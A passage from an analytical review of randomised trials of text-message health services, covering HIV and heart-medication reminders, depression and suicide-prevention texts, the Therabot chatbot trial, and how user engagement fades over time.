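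There are good reasons to expect reminders to affect the virus less than they affect whether people take their tablets. Someone who goes from taking 96% of doses to 99% was probably virally suppressed already, and someone who has stopped treatment altogether needs more than a reminder. Missed doses also matter less with current HIV drugs than with those WelTel's patients took, so preventing them has less effect on the virus.

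### Whether two-way messaging is what works

Sun and colleagues found that only two-way texting improved adherence, with an odds ratio of 1.69 (1.22 to 2.34). People who design conversational services often cite this kind of finding to argue that if an occasional "sawa" or "shida" helps, a real conversation should help more.

But the finding mostly repeats WelTel's result. WelTel's odds ratio was about 1.6, and judging by the width of the pooled interval, WelTel supplied roughly nine-tenths of the statistical weight. The review also made its comparison between separate trials, which differed in country, patients and how they measured adherence. And Pop-Eleches's weekly texts worked without replies.

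A fairer test randomises patients in the same clinics to one-way or two-way texts. *SMS messaging to improve retention and viral suppression* (Kinuthia, Ronen and colleagues, 2021) reports such a trial with 824 pregnant women with HIV in Kenya, using an earlier version of the Mobile WACh service. One group got weekly one-way texts, a second got texts that ended with a question and could write to a nurse at any time, and a control group got no texts. Over two years after the birth, the virus was unsuppressed in 11.2% of blood tests in the one-way group, 8.5% in the two-way group and 9.6% in the control group. Neither text group differed significantly from the control group. Women in all three groups came to about 88% or 89% of their visits on time.

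Suppression was slightly better with two-way texting, and the results don't rule out a worthwhile benefit. The interval for two-way texts compared with no texts runs from a 48% reduction in unsuppressed tests to a 23% increase. Most of the women were doing well anyway, which left little room for improvement.

*Behaviourally-Informed Two-Way Text Messaging to Improve Return to HIV Care* (Njuguna, Mistri and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger randomised trial in South Africa, with 4,500 people who had missed an HIV appointment by more than four weeks. Half got a one-way text inviting them back. The other half got a two-way text with a question about why they had missed the appointment and five numbered answers. Anyone who replied got a second text suited to their reason. Within 45 days, 27.9% of the one-way group and 27.2% of the two-way group had returned to care. Given the trial's size, the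 two-way texts are unlikely to have brought back even three more people in every 100 than the one-way texts did.

However, only 11% of the two-way group saw a tailored message, because the network confirmed delivery of only 59% of the texts and about a fifth of the people who got the question answered it. Even if the tailored message had persuaded an extra one in ten of those who saw it to return, the whole group's return rate would have risen by about one percentage point, too little for the trial to detect. Njuguna and colleagues suggest that the opening question may also have sounded like a reproach. People who replied were no more likely to return than those who did not.

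This was also a very limited form of two-way messaging, with one question, a menu and no person replying. The hybrid service in Malawi offered much more. *Evaluating the effect of interactive two-way texting on 6-month antiretroviral therapy outcomes* (Kiruthu-Kamamia, Klabbers and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 442 people who had just started HIV treatment. The texting group got weekly encouragement and appointment reminders, and could write freely to clinic staff about rescheduling or other non-medical problems. About 86% sent at least one message.

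In the texting group, 60% of patients came to every refill visit within two days of the appointment, compared with 47% of the control group. But in both groups, 91% were still in care at six months. Among patients with a blood test result, the virus was suppressed in 97.5% of the texting group and 93.2% of the control group. That difference could be due to chance, and more than a quarter of patients had no test result.

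An earlier study of the same service found a much larger benefit. Feldacker, Klabbers and colleagues (2024), in *The effect of proactive, interactive, two-way texting on 12-month retention*, compared 468 people who chose to join with similar patients who had started treatment before the service existed. After a year, 91% of the texting group were still in care, compared with 76% of the earlier patients. But the people who joined could read and had a phone with them, and many of the earlier patients, who started treatment between November 2019 and November 2020, had their first year disrupted by the pandemic. The randomised trial was shorter, but it avoided both problems and found no gain in retention.

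Patients in the Malawian control group had a "buddy", a trained person living with HIV who counselled them at the clinic and phoned to remind them of visits. The texting group had no buddy. Software and a few staff therefore kept as many people in care as a more labour-intensive service did, and their patients were more punctual. For a clinic short of workers, that may be worth more than a small gain in retention, and AI could extend this kind of benefit.

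Two-way services have also struggled outside their first trials. In *Text messaging for maternal and infant retention*, Odeny, Hughes and colleagues (2019) introduced a two-way service in 20 ordinary clinics after it had raised HIV testing of newborns in an earlier Kenyan trial. About 91% of babies had a test by eight weeks with the service and 85% without it, but most of that gap disappeared once the analysis allowed for improvement over time in all the clinics. The researchers had planned for a testing rate of only 40% without texts, so better routine care had already produced most of the increase they hoped to get from texting. Liu and colleagues also class WelTel's weekly check-in as ineffective in a later Kenyan trial of 700 people that used it to keep patients in care.

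The ability to reply therefore doesn't seem to be what the ineffective reminders lacked. The evidence is still compatible with a benefit from check-ins that quickly lead to a call from someone who can solve the problem, which WelTel provided and the South African menu did not.

### Plain reminders, persuasion and a scripted chatbot

The Nudge trial, conducted with heart patients in Colorado, is the most informative trial for anyone planning to add AI to reminders. *Personalized Patient Data and Behavioral Nudges to Improve Adherence*, by Ho, Glorioso and colleagues, reports the trial, which compared increasingly elaborate messages with one another and with usual care.

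Three health systems posted letters to 13,444 adults who took medicine for high blood pressure, high cholesterol, diabetes or heart disease. About one in ten opted out. Software checked pharmacy records daily and randomised patients to one of four groups when they were a week late for a refill. The trial enrolled 9,501 people, of whom about half were Hispanic and more than a quarter preferred Spanish.

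One group got usual care without texts. The second got plain reminders that a named drug was due for a refill. The third got persuasive messages based on behavioural research. PC Med Project's *RCT Results* gives an example that greets the patient by name, mentions the missed refill and asks for a numbered reply about when the patient will collect it. The fourth group got the persuasive messages plus a chatbot that asked what was keeping them from refilling and gave pre-written answers. Patients got up to five messages over ten days, and the messages stopped once they refilled. Pharmacists answered clinical questions.

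The main outcome was the share of days on which the patient had medicine available, according to pharmacy records.

| | Usual care | Plain reminder | Persuasive reminder | Persuasive reminder and chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Days covered, first 3 months | 56.2% | 61.4% | 61.1% | 61.6% |
| Days covered, 12 months | 60.6% | 62.0% | 62.3% | 63.0% |
| Adjusted difference from usual care, 12 months | | +2.2 points | +2.0 points | +2.3 points |
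| Typical length of first gap | 15 days | 9 days | 9 days | 10 days |
| Typical length of later gaps | 20 days | 16 days | 17 days | 15 days |

At three months, all three texting groups were about five points ahead of usual care. These differences were statistically significant, but the comparison was not part of the original plan. At 12 months, the lead was about two points, and none of the three differences was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Emergency visits, hospital admissions and deaths did not differ between the groups.

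Ho and colleagues attribute the shrinking lead to the familiar tendency of interventions to wear off. The table suggests that the lead also shrank because many usual-care patients refilled later. Their group's coverage rose, while coverage in the texting groups did not fall.

Five percentage points over three months is about five extra days with medicine, and two points over a year is about eight. The reminders seem to have shortened the first gap in medication by several days and later gaps by slightly less, so "no effect at 12 months" is a little too harsh. The two-point difference would probably have been statistically significant if the researchers had combined the three texting groups, but eight more days of tablets a year is a small gain for people who go without for about 140.

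The three kinds of message did equally well, with no detectable benefit from persuasive wording or the chatbot. The chatbot and plain-reminder groups differed by about a tenth of a point, with a margin of error of roughly two points either way. *Learnings from Implementation Strategies to Improve Lipid Management* reports a result in the same direction from an Australian trial of personalised texts. The trial randomised 1,424 people who had recently had a heart attack or similar emergency, and found no effect on adherence or cholesterol after a year.

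The chatbot did get more people to reply. In *Engagement With Text Messaging Improves Cardiovascular Medication Adherence* (Shore-Plavec, Zucker and colleagues, 2025), 52% of the chatbot group answered at least one message, compared with 40% of the plain-reminder group. Despite its title, the paper is poor evidence that replying helps. After adjustment for age, illness and other differences, people who replied had medicine on 15% more of their days than people who did not. But even those whose only recorded choice was to text "STOP" were almost ten points ahead of people who did not reply, and opting out can hardly have improved their adherence. People who read and answer messages are probably also better at managing their prescriptions, just as the women who wrote most to nurses in Kenya differed from those who wrote least.

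If replying itself raised coverage by 15 points, the additional repliers in the group randomly assigned to the chatbot should have lifted its coverage almost two points above that of the plain-reminder group. The actual difference was close to zero, which hints that the effect of replying was smaller, but the margin of error is too wide to rule out 15 points.

### One more refill for every 42 people

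A newer trial confirms that reminders work in the short term. Kaiser Permanente's *Digital reminders increase statin prescription refills* (2026) describes ADHERE-ASCVD, which randomised 20,604 of its members in northern California. All had heart disease or diabetes and had been filling their statin prescriptions less than 80% of the time. On average, they had last filled one nearly seven months earlier.

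Everyone could get the pharmacy's standard reminder. Three groups also got a new message explaining why the drug mattered and how to reorder it, sent by text, ordinary email or the patient portal. Within 14 days, 14.4% of people who got the new message had refilled their prescription, compared with 12.0% of the others. That is one extra refill for every 42 people contacted. The researchers then sent a second message to most of the people who hadn't refilled. Of those who got it, 13.0% refilled, compared with 10.4% of those who didn't.

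HCPLive's *ADHERE-ASCVD* (2026) also reports that sending the second message through a different channel made no significant difference. After 28 days, 24.9% of people in the outreach groups had refilled their prescriptions, compared with 21.2% under usual care. Kaiser's chief research officer for the region concludes that the number of reminders matters more than the method.

These gains are worth having, because the messages cost almost nothing and a statin prevents heart attacks for years if people take it. But reminders should look most effective when the outcome is a refill within a month. Nudge also had a clear early effect, and most of it had disappeared by the end of the year. Three-quarters of the people Kaiser contacted still had no statin after four weeks. In an editorial quoted by epocrates, the cardiologist Luke Laffin doubts that any low-effort outreach can produce lasting gains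 in most such patients. For people whom reminders don't reach, its summary suggests drugs injected twice a year, which remove the daily decision.

### Which causes of missed doses a message can remove

Forgetting is the easiest cause of missed doses to fix. In *Randomised Trial of Text Messaging on Adherence to Cardiovascular Preventive Treatment*, Wald, Bestwick and colleagues (2014) spent six months texting London patients who had been prescribed medicine to prevent cardiovascular disease. They asked each time whether the patients had taken their tablets and, if not, why. In the texting group, 9% took less than 80% of their medicine, compared with 25% of the control group. About two-thirds of the texted patients said that a message had reminded them of a forgotten dose at least once.

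The trial was small and relied on patients' own reports, but it shows a second way texts can help. About 13% of the patients who received texts had stopped taking the drug because they worried about side effects or doubted that it worked, and started again after staff followed up. A reminder alone would not have settled those worries, because someone had to find out about them and answer them convincingly.

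Texts can also help patients who are unsure of practical details. In the South African trial, 41% of those who replied had missed their appointment because they were out of town. They received a reply saying that any nearby clinic would give them medicine, even without a transfer letter, and that they could ask for extra supplies before travelling. A patient who hadn't known this could act on it at once, if the clinic followed the rules.

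Another 31% said they still had medicine, so a missed appointment does not always mean a missed dose. A service that treats every late visit as a lapse in treatment will annoy some people who are taking their tablets as they should.

Text messages can't remove some of the other causes. A text can tell a patient that a drug is cheaper elsewhere, or save her a bus fare by warning that the clinic has run out, but she may still be unable to afford the drug or find it in stock. HIV treatment is free in South Africa's public clinics, yet people there still stop because of work, travel and money. In Njuguna and colleagues' trial, sixteen people answered that the clinic was unfriendly. They got a tailored reply, but only three came back. Stigma is even harder to address by text, and a message about HIV on a shared phone can make it worse.

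This mix of causes would explain much of the pattern in the trials. A reminder quickly helps people who had forgotten, many of whom would have remembered a week or two later. It does little for the rest, no matter how often the clinic sends it or how well it is worded.

### What the chatbot's failure says about language models

The plan for the Nudge trial, *The NUDGE trial pragmatic trial to enhance cardiovascular medication adherence*, described an "artificial intelligent" chatbot, but patients got a menu with pre-written answers. Ho and colleagues suggest that AI chatbots could instead hold conversations suited to each patient's needs. They plan to study whether machine learning and AI can do better over the long term, according to CU Anschutz's *New JAMA Study Shows Text Messages Can Be Ineffective*.

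The scripted chatbot's failure doesn't show that an LLM would fail. About 15% of the chatbot group sent something other than a number or a standard word, which a menu can't handle well. An LLM could answer these messages in English or Spanish, ask what the patient meant, and notice a worry about side effects that the script didn't cover. The London trial suggests that this would help some people.

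Still, most of the obstacles in Nudge were unrelated to the quality of the answers. Almost half the chatbot group never replied to any message, so a better conversation would not have helped them unless it also had a better opening. If an LLM had raised coverage by ten points among the 15% who wrote freely, a large gain, the average for the whole group would have risen by only 1.5 points, too little for a trial of nearly 10,000 people to detect reliably.

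A slide presentation by the Nudge team, also called *Personalized Patient Data and Behavioral Nudges to Improve Adherence*, reports that patients' questions to the pharmacists were mainly about the logistics and cost of refills. The texting system was not connected to the pharmacy, so neither the script nor an LLM in its place could have reordered the drug. An LLM allowed to place the order, move the appointment or find a cheaper equivalent would be a different service from any these trials tested. Its advantage would come mostly from being able to take these actions, and a simple "reply 1 to reorder" option might provide much of the same benefit.

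## Mental health support by text: what the trials changed

Helping someone with depression by text is harder than reminding them to take medication, because the text has to change how they feel, or at least what they do on a bad day. Trials that could be pooled reliably suggest a benefit of one or two points on a 27-point depression scale, and in the largest trial, supportive texts did no better than texts asking people to rate their mood. Occasional texts after a suicidal crisis look more promising, but mainly on secondary outcomes or in results that could change with the outcomes of a few participants.

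### Daily encouragement

Much of the Canadian research comes from a group led by the psychiatrist Vincent Agyapong. *Randomized controlled pilot trial of supportive text messages for patients with depression* (Agyapong, Juhás and colleagues, 2017) randomised 73 patients at clinics in Fort McMurray, in northern Alberta. For three months, 35 of them got two texts a day, which therapists had written with patients using the principles of cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT). One began, "Letting go of resentment is a gift you give yourself." Others gave practical advice, such as noting which activities lift your mood. All 35 got the same messages in the same order. The other 38 got a text every two weeks thanking them for taking part.

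The trial measured depression on the Beck Depression Inventory, which runs from 0 to 63. Over three months, scores fell from 40.1 to 20.8 in the group that got supportive texts and from 36.3 to 24.9 in the control group. The published effect of 0.67 SD compares those two falls. This overstates the benefit of the texts, because the supportive-text group started almost four points worse and very high scores tend to fall anyway. At three months the groups were only 4.1 points apart. The paper's test statistics suggest a difference of about six points, or roughly half an SD, after adjusting for starting scores.

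That would still be a useful effect for something so cheap, but only 63 patients completed the trial, and they knew which texts they had received when they rated their own mood. The researchers had hoped for scores 30% below the control group's, but they were 16% below. *The Text4HealthyAging Program* lists three randomised trials in Ireland and Canada that favoured supportive texts, one of them by nearly eight points.

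Alberta launched Text4Mood, a daily text-message service open to the public, in January 2016 without waiting for larger trials. For *Cross-sectional survey evaluating Text4Mood*, Agyapong, Mrklas and colleagues (2016) sent a questionnaire to its 4,111 active subscribers. According to *The Text4HealthyAging Program*, 83% of subscribers reported that the messages had improved their wellbeing. The survey had no comparison group, and people who disliked the messages could already have unsubscribed.

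Text4Hope followed in March 2020 and had more than 54,000 subscribers by July 2021, according to *Augmenting Mental Health Support for Patients*. *Mental Health Outreach via Supportive Text Messages during the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Agyapong, Shalaby and colleagues, 2021) compared people who had received six weeks of texts with people who had just signed up. On the PHQ-9, a questionnaire on which a score of 10 or more out of 27 suggests depression, the average was 8.60 after six weeks of texts and 11.08 among new subscribers. Thoughts of suicide or self-harm were also less common among those who had received the texts, at 17% compared with 27%.

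Surveying both groups over the same weeks removed the effect of the pandemic getting better or worse, but not the effect of when people subscribe. Many presumably sign up when they feel especially bad, and would feel somewhat better six weeks later without any texts. The six-week group also contained only people who had stayed and answered the survey, while about a quarter of subscribers opted out within three months. Agyapong and colleagues say that they did not randomise anyone, but later papers are less careful. *Augmenting Mental Health Support for Patients* calls the study a randomised trial, and *Naturalistic randomized controlled trial demonstrating effectiveness of Text4Hope* uses the same non-randomised design with male subscribers, despite its title.

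A much better test came from California. Arévalo Avalos, Rosales and colleagues (2025), in *Personalizing a mental health texting intervention using reinforcement learning*, randomised 1,121 adults to one of three versions of StayWell, a 60-day service. One group got supportive texts that a learning algorithm chose for each person, another got randomly chosen ones, and the control group got only texts asking about their mood. Depression scores fell by about 25% across the trial, with no significant difference between the groups.

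This result makes Text4Hope's figures look much less impressive. Its six-week group scored 22% lower than new subscribers, and StayWell's participants improved by about as much whichever texts they got. StayWell suggests that neither the encouraging content nor the algorithm's choices added much, though texting could still be useful because rating your mood regularly may itself help. The trial could also have missed a small benefit, because even with equal groups and no dropouts it would reliably detect only differences of about 0.2 SD or more, and dropouts would make it less sensitive.

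Agyapong's group has since tried daily texts with people leaving psychiatric hospital. *Supportive Text Messaging and Peer Support for Patients* (Mao, Shalaby and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with 1,098 patients at ten Alberta sites that switched from usual care to texting in random order. Neither depression nor suicidal thoughts differed significantly between the texting and usual-care groups at six weeks or three months. A third group also got weekly sessions with a trained peer, but clinicians picked those patients because they were at higher risk, so comparisons with that group mean little.

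Only 20% of the patients completed the six-week survey, and 15% completed the six-month survey. The paper reports significant overall differences in anxiety and depression at six months, but no two groups differed significantly, and the test statistics it prints would not normally count as significant. Because so few patients responded, the trial cannot show whether the intervention helped.

| Study | Comparison | Depression score with supportive texts | Depression score without |
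|---|---|---|---|
| Fort McMurray, 3 months | Thank-you text every two weeks | 20.8 of 63 | 24.9 of 63 |
| Text4Hope, 6 weeks | New subscribers, not randomised | 8.6 of 27 | 11.1 of 27 |
| StayWell, 60 days | Texts asking about mood | Fell by about a quarter | No significant difference |
| After hospital, 6 weeks | Usual care | 11.1 of 27 | 12.5 of 27 (not significant) |

### What the pooled effect is worth in points

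*Deceptively Simple yet Profoundly Impactful*, a 2024 review of health texting, summarises two meta-analyses of texting for depression. *Effectiveness of text messaging interventions for the management of depression* (Senanayake et al., 2019) pooled seven randomised trials with 845 patients and found a benefit of 0.23 SD (95% interval −0.02 to 0.48). *Text messages to reduce depressive symptoms* (Cox et al., 2020) pooled seven interventions with 1,918 participants and found a benefit of 0.27 SD (−0.01 to 0.54). Both results just miss statistical significance, and both predate StayWell.

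PHQ-9 scores among Text4Hope's subscribers had a standard deviation of about six points, so 0.23 SD equals 1.4 points out of 27, with an interval from slightly worse than no texts to almost three points better. The figure from Cox and colleagues comes to 1.6 points. The PHQ-9's severity bands are five points wide, so the average patient would move less than a third of the way from one band to the next, such as from moderate to mild depression. Some people might gain much more and others nothing.

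The average also combines different treatments. Of the nine trials that Senanayake and colleagues reviewed, five used texts alone, and the others combined them with CBT or with behavioural activation, which encourages people to return to activities they have given up. The trials' results varied by more than chance would explain. The comparison groups matter too, since a service looks more effective when compared with a waiting list than with another set of friendly texts.

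Cox and colleagues found larger benefits in trials where messages were about mood, drew on CBT and came at least twice a week. This finding compares separate trials, so it has the same weakness as the claim that two-way texting works better for HIV patients. StayWell's messages also drew on CBT, and they did no better than questions about mood.

### Young adults who are not in treatment

Young adults are an obvious group to reach by text because many have symptoms but no therapist. Northwestern University's *Digital Mental Health Service for Non-Treatment Seeking Young Adults* describes a trial, led by Jonah Meyerhoff and David Mohr, for people aged 18 to 25 who are not in treatment and do not plan to seek it. Meyerhoff and Mohr recruited participants from the website of Mental Health America, an advocacy organisation that lets people check themselves for depression and anxiety online.

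For eight weeks, participants got interactive texts adapted to them by machine learning, the same kind of texts without adaptation, or weekly links to educational pages. Anyone in the first two groups who stopped responding for five days during the first two weeks was randomised again, either to be contacted by a human coach or not. This design can test whether adapting the messages helps and whether contact from a coach gets people to respond again.

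The trial has finished, but its registry entry gives no results. It was a feasibility study with 120 participants, and a comparison of two groups of 40 would reliably detect only differences larger than about 0.6 SD, almost three times the pooled effect of texting. Participants needed a smartphone to open the links, and the researchers excluded anyone with a suicide plan and the intention to act on it. A good result would therefore be little evidence of how well the support works on basic phones or for people in immediate danger.

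Mental Health America now runs a related public service, Small Steps SMS. *Framing Helper Therapy to Support User Engagement* describes it as automated and rules-based. On the fourth day, for example, it asks users to write a supportive message to someone else with similar problems. Clinicians later review these messages for possible sharing, but the exercise is mainly meant to help the writer. In a pilot with 5,000 participants, people used the eight-week programme for 38 days on average, according to Microsoft's *Providing mental health assistance via text messages for young adults*. This shows that many were willing to keep using it, but not that they felt better.

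Mason, Coatsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Testing Mechanisms of Change for Text Message–Delivered Cognitive Behavioral Therapy*, concluded that CBT by text reduced depressive symptoms in young adults. But their control group was on a waiting list, which is an easy comparison to beat, as the improvement in all of StayWell's groups shows.

### Caring contacts after a suicidal crisis

Caring contacts are brief messages that express concern without asking for anything, teaching skills or giving appointment reminders. The idea began with letters that the psychiatrist Jerome Motto sent to patients who had refused further treatment after a hospital stay for depression or suicidal behaviour. In 2001, Motto and Alan Bostrom reported fewer suicides in the first two years among patients assigned to receive letters than among those who got none.

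Katherine Comtois and colleagues tested the idea by text with US soldiers and Marines, in a trial published in *JAMA Psychiatry* in 2019. All 658 participants had suicidal thoughts when they joined the trial, and 44% had attempted suicide before. Half got usual care alone, and the other half also got 11 texts over a year, closely spaced at first and then every month or two, including one on their birthday.

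| Outcome | Caring texts | Usual care | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current suicidal thoughts (main outcome) | | | No significant difference |
| Hospital admission or medical evacuation for suicide risk (main outcome) | | | No significant difference |
| Emergency department visits | | | No significant difference |
| Any suicidal thoughts during the year | 80% (172 of 216) | 88% (179 of 204) | Odds ratio 0.56 (0.33 to 0.95) |
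| Suicide attempt during the year | 9% (21 of 233) | 15% (34 of 228) | Odds ratio 0.52 (0.29 to 0.92) |

If the last row is right, one fewer person attempts suicide for every 17 who receive the texts, which is a very large effect for 11 texts. But the difference between the groups is 13 people, and almost 200 participants had no 12-month assessment. Attempts were one of several secondary outcomes, and the trial found no effect on either of its two main outcomes. Admissions for suicide risk did not fall either, which is a little odd if attempts fell so much. The texts may have helped people get through their worst moments without changing how they felt the rest of the time, but chance could produce the same pattern.

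A later Australian trial makes chance a less convincing explanation. Garry Stevens and colleagues, writing in the *British Journal of Psychiatry* in 2024, randomly assigned 804 people treated for self-harm at Sydney hospitals to receive usual care, either alone or with nine automated texts over a year. The texting group had about 22% fewer repeat hospital visits for self-harm over two years, but the time until a person's first repeat visit did not differ between the groups. The texts therefore seem to have reduced how often some people came back rather than whether they came back, and a few people with many visits can strongly affect the total number of visits.

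Together, the trials justify sending such texts, which cost very little, but they don't settle whether the texts prevent suicide. They also give no reason to assume that a fuller service would do more. Mao and colleagues found that daily advice after a hospital stay had no detectable effect on suicidal thoughts, and in another trial, online skills training was followed by more self-harm. An LLM could hardly improve on a one-line message of concern. It could answer people who write back, but the service would then be a conversation rather than a message that requires nothing of the recipient.

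### Depression around childbirth

In the Mobile WACh NEO pilot in Kenya, 572 of the 800 women completed a depression questionnaire both in late pregnancy and 14 weeks after birth. *Perinatal depression and its impact on infant outcomes and maternal-nurse SMS communication* reports that a third of them had raised scores at least once. These women could text a nurse for free, so the study shows whether women with depression use such a service as much as others do.

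Women with raised scores in pregnancy used the service less, typically sending 14 messages compared with 25 for the other women. The gap shrank to 9% after the researchers adjusted for shared phones and the women's usual texting habits. That adjustment may go too far, because one of those habits was how often a woman said she replied to the service's messages, which is close to what the study was trying to explain.

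The difference was most worrying when a baby fell ill. Among mothers whose babies needed care, 19% of those with raised scores in pregnancy (15 of 79) asked the nurse about the illness, compared with 32% of those who never had a raised score (54 of 167). These numbers are small, and the researchers made many such comparisons. Still, babies of mothers with raised scores were slightly more likely to fall ill, so these mothers had at least as much reason to ask. The study probably missed some of the women who were struggling most, because 41% of the women without complete data had raised scores in pregnancy.

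The researchers suggest that a service could use a low reply rate to screen for depression, but the reply counts of women with and without raised depression scores overlapped heavily. The middle half of women with raised scores sent between 5 and 38 messages, and the middle half of the others sent between 8 and 44. A rule that flagged women who rarely replied would flag many who were just busy and miss those who kept writing while depressed, so asking directly would work better.

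Eric Green and colleagues went further with Healthy Moms, also in Kenya, which used a chatbot called Zuri to deliver Thinking Healthy, a World Health Organization programme based on CBT, by text. Their study, published in 2020, is outdated as a test of AI because Zuri was far more limited than an LLM. It also doesn't show that the service worked, because each woman served as her own comparison, rating her mood by text before and after she started using Zuri.

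The pilot cohort shows why that design is so weak for perinatal depression. Of the 163 women with raised depression scores in pregnancy, only 27 still had them 14 weeks after the birth, although the texts were not tailored to depression. A chatbot introduced in late pregnancy would have appeared to cure most of these women. The full Mobile WACh NEO trial found no difference in mothers' mental health, but its main analysis covered all the women, so it may have missed a benefit for the minority who got messages about depression.

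### What text removes and what it adds

A counsellor on the phone can hear a shaky voice or a long pause, and on video can see that someone has been crying. A text service has only the words and the times they arrived. Silence is especially hard to interpret because it may mean that the person is in danger, has fallen asleep, has run out of battery or has not yet received the last message. Designers can add a little tone to the service's own messages. According to *Designing Digital Mental Health Tools to Support the Needs of Black Adults*, Small Steps includes texts as short as "Good morning" to make the exchange feel more natural, but these do not convey the user's tone to the service.

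For many patients, the loss may not matter much. Edwards (2025), in *Can Texting Your Therapist Work?*, reports a trial that randomised 850 adults with mild to moderate depression to weekly video sessions or unlimited messaging with a licensed therapist. After 12 weeks, both groups had improved by similar amounts. Without an untreated group, the trial can't show how much of that improvement came from therapy. Because a trained person read every message, the result is better evidence about messaging as a channel than about software.

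Text also has advantages. Someone in a crowded house can write about suicidal thoughts without being overheard. Both people can think before answering. The messages stay on the phone, so a user can reread advice on a bad night and a nurse can check what she said last week.

The same record can put a user at risk. In the Kenyan cohort, 14% of the women shared their phone. Ten of the 19 women who reported physical abuse during pregnancy had raised depression scores, compared with about a third of all the women. So some of the people with the most reason to write privately live with someone who may read their messages.

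### What Therabot had that a text service lacks

The strongest evidence for an AI therapist comes from a trial of Therabot, a generative chatbot app, which Michael Heinz, Nicholas Jacobson and colleagues at Dartmouth College published in *NEJM AI* in March 2025. They randomised 210 adults with symptoms of depression or anxiety, or at high risk of an eating disorder, to four weeks of Therabot or a waiting list. Among those with depression, PHQ-9 scores fell by 6.1 points with Therabot and by 2.6 points on the waiting list.

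The 3.5-point gap is more than twice the pooled effect of texting, and Therabot ran on a language model that is now far out of date. Part of the gap may be due to the control group being on a waiting list, with no attention and no reason to expect improvement. But even half the gap would be a larger benefit than the texting trials have found on average.

People used Therabot for more than six hours on average, which allowed long exchanges about their own circumstances. Such exchanges are awkward and expensive over SMS, because a long reply has to be sent in several parts. Limiting each reply to one part would make the service more like the daily texts than like Therabot.

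The researchers also excluded people with active suicidal thoughts, mania or psychosis. Operators of a public text service can ask about these symptoms, but users may not answer truthfully, and someone who was well when they joined may be suicidal a month later.

Finally, staff read the conversations. They stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as expressions of suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct inappropriate responses from Therabot, such as medical advice. That is 28 interventions for 106 users. At the same rate, a service with 10,000 users would need more than 2,600 interventions, and its staff would have to read every conversation to find where they were needed.

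## How use fades, and whether adaptive or conversational systems slow it

A service can only help people who still receive and read its messages. Two of the largest maternity programmes, one in South Africa and one in India, lost 15% and 22% of their users within months. Software that selects users for staff to phone can slow this loss a little. LLMs get people who already message a service to write more, but there is little evidence yet that they keep people using it for longer.

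### Delivery, reading, replying and acting

Researchers use "engagement" to mean at least four things: the message reached the phone, the user read it, the user replied, or the user did what it recommended. The share of users can drop sharply from one to the next. *WhatsApp-Based Intervention for Diabetes Prevention and Care in Argentina* describes a programme that enrolled 11,029 people. WhatsApp delivered the invitation to 77% of them, 71% opened it and 52% agreed to take part. An SMS service could have counted deliveries and replies, but it could not have distinguished people who read the invitation and didn't reply from people who never read it.

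| | SMS | Automated voice call | WhatsApp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery | Network status report, sometimes missing | Call record | Status report |
| Reading or listening | Not visible | Seconds listened | Read receipt, unless the user has turned it off |
| Replying | Texts received | Key presses or calls back | Messages received |
| Acting | Not visible | Not visible | Not visible |

To find out whether people acted, researchers need a survey, a clinic record or a device such as an electronic pill bottle. These cost money, so many services report replies instead.

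Reply counts depend heavily on how a service works, so a less convenient service can look more engaging. In *MomConnect*, Kastrau, Symington and colleagues (2024) compared several versions of the South African service. Women using the standard WhatsApp version got an appointment reminder and had to ask for the accompanying health information, on three separate days if they wanted all of it. They wrote on about five more days than women whose messages already contained the information.

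### What a steady loss looks like

The simplest model assumes that a service loses the same share of its remaining users every week:

share still active = (1 − weekly loss)^weeks

If a service loses 5% of its users each week, about 49% of users (0.95^14) are still active after 14 weeks and about 26% after six months. Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues (2026) report in *Decisions and Deployment* that about 22% of women drop out of mMitra, an Indian service of recorded voice calls, within three months. By the same formula, that is a loss of about 1.9% a week. If that rate continued, 37% of the women would be left after a year.

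The early dropout rate probably doesn't last, because some users are more likely to leave than others. Suppose half of a service's users each have a 10% chance of leaving in any week, and the other half a 1% chance. The service loses 5.5% of its users in the first week. If that rate held, 23% would remain after six months. But 42% would actually remain, because most of the users who were likely to leave would go early. Forecasts based on the first few weeks therefore tend to underestimate how many users will stay.

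The formula also doesn't allow for changes in the rate of drop-off around events such as a birth, or for people who stop listening and start again later. It probably fits loss from changed phone numbers best, since people change SIM cards at all sorts of times.

Researchers can avoid assuming a constant dropout rate by drawing a Kaplan–Meier curve, which multiplies together the share of users who stayed in each successive period. *Predicting Attrition in a Text-Based Nutrition Education Program* does this for 972 parents in a US programme run through primary schools. On average 86% stayed, ranging from 74% at one school to 95% at another. Some parents who had not left the programme may have stopped reading the messages months earlier.

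### Why women in the Kenyan trial kept writing

Use barely faded in Mobile WACh NEO, the Kenyan trial in which women could text a nurse. Peng and colleagues report that over a median of 14 weeks, women received 58 automated texts, sent 24 of their own and got 14 replies from nurses. About 93% wrote at least once, though a quarter sent nine messages or fewer.

| Time relative to the birth | Messages per woman per week |
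|---|---|
| 10 weeks to 2 weeks before | 1.6 |
| Last week before | 2.4 |
| Week of the birth | 4.5 |
| Following week | 4.0 |
| Two weeks after, until the end | 1.8 |

Women wrote slightly more at the end than at the beginning. They wrote most when they had most to ask about, but the automated texts were also most frequent then, so the sending schedule partly explains the peak. The women's messages were typically around 30 characters long, compared with about 100 for the nurses' replies. About one in ten of the women's messages was just a thank-you or an acknowledgement.

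Dropout followed a different pattern in MomConnect, which registered 532,030 women in 2016. About 10% dropped out because their messages stopped arriving, 5% asked to leave, and 85% went on to receive messages about their baby. Deliveries failed most often because the text expired, which usually suggests that the number is no longer in use. Women could not change their registered number, so a new SIM card could end the service for someone who still wanted it.

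Of the women who opted out, 29% gave a miscarriage, a stillbirth or the death of their baby as the reason, and only 7% said the messages weren't useful. Most of the rest chose "other". Better-written messages would not have kept many of these women enrolled, but some of the larger group whose messages stopped arriving might have stayed if they'd had a simple way to update their phone number.

The 85% figure measures delivery, so it doesn't show how many women were still reading. Still, there are good reasons to expect a trial like Mobile WACh NEO to hold people's attention better than a national programme. It recruited women late in pregnancy, shortly before they were likely to have the most questions, and stopped six weeks after the birth, whereas MomConnect's messages can run for 21 months. More than 99% of the women in the Kenyan trial said they could read and write texts without help.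 Researchers also saw them again two and six weeks after the birth.

The trial also had 12 nurses for 2,505 women. Since the women joined over more than two years and each took part for about 14 weeks, on average about 280 were enrolled at any time, or fewer than 25 per nurse. No national programme could afford that level of staffing. An LLM could answer messages at a much lower cost, but it would not reproduce the clinic visits, the short duration or the careful recruitment, and the trial can't show which of these features kept women writing.

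### Choosing whom to phone

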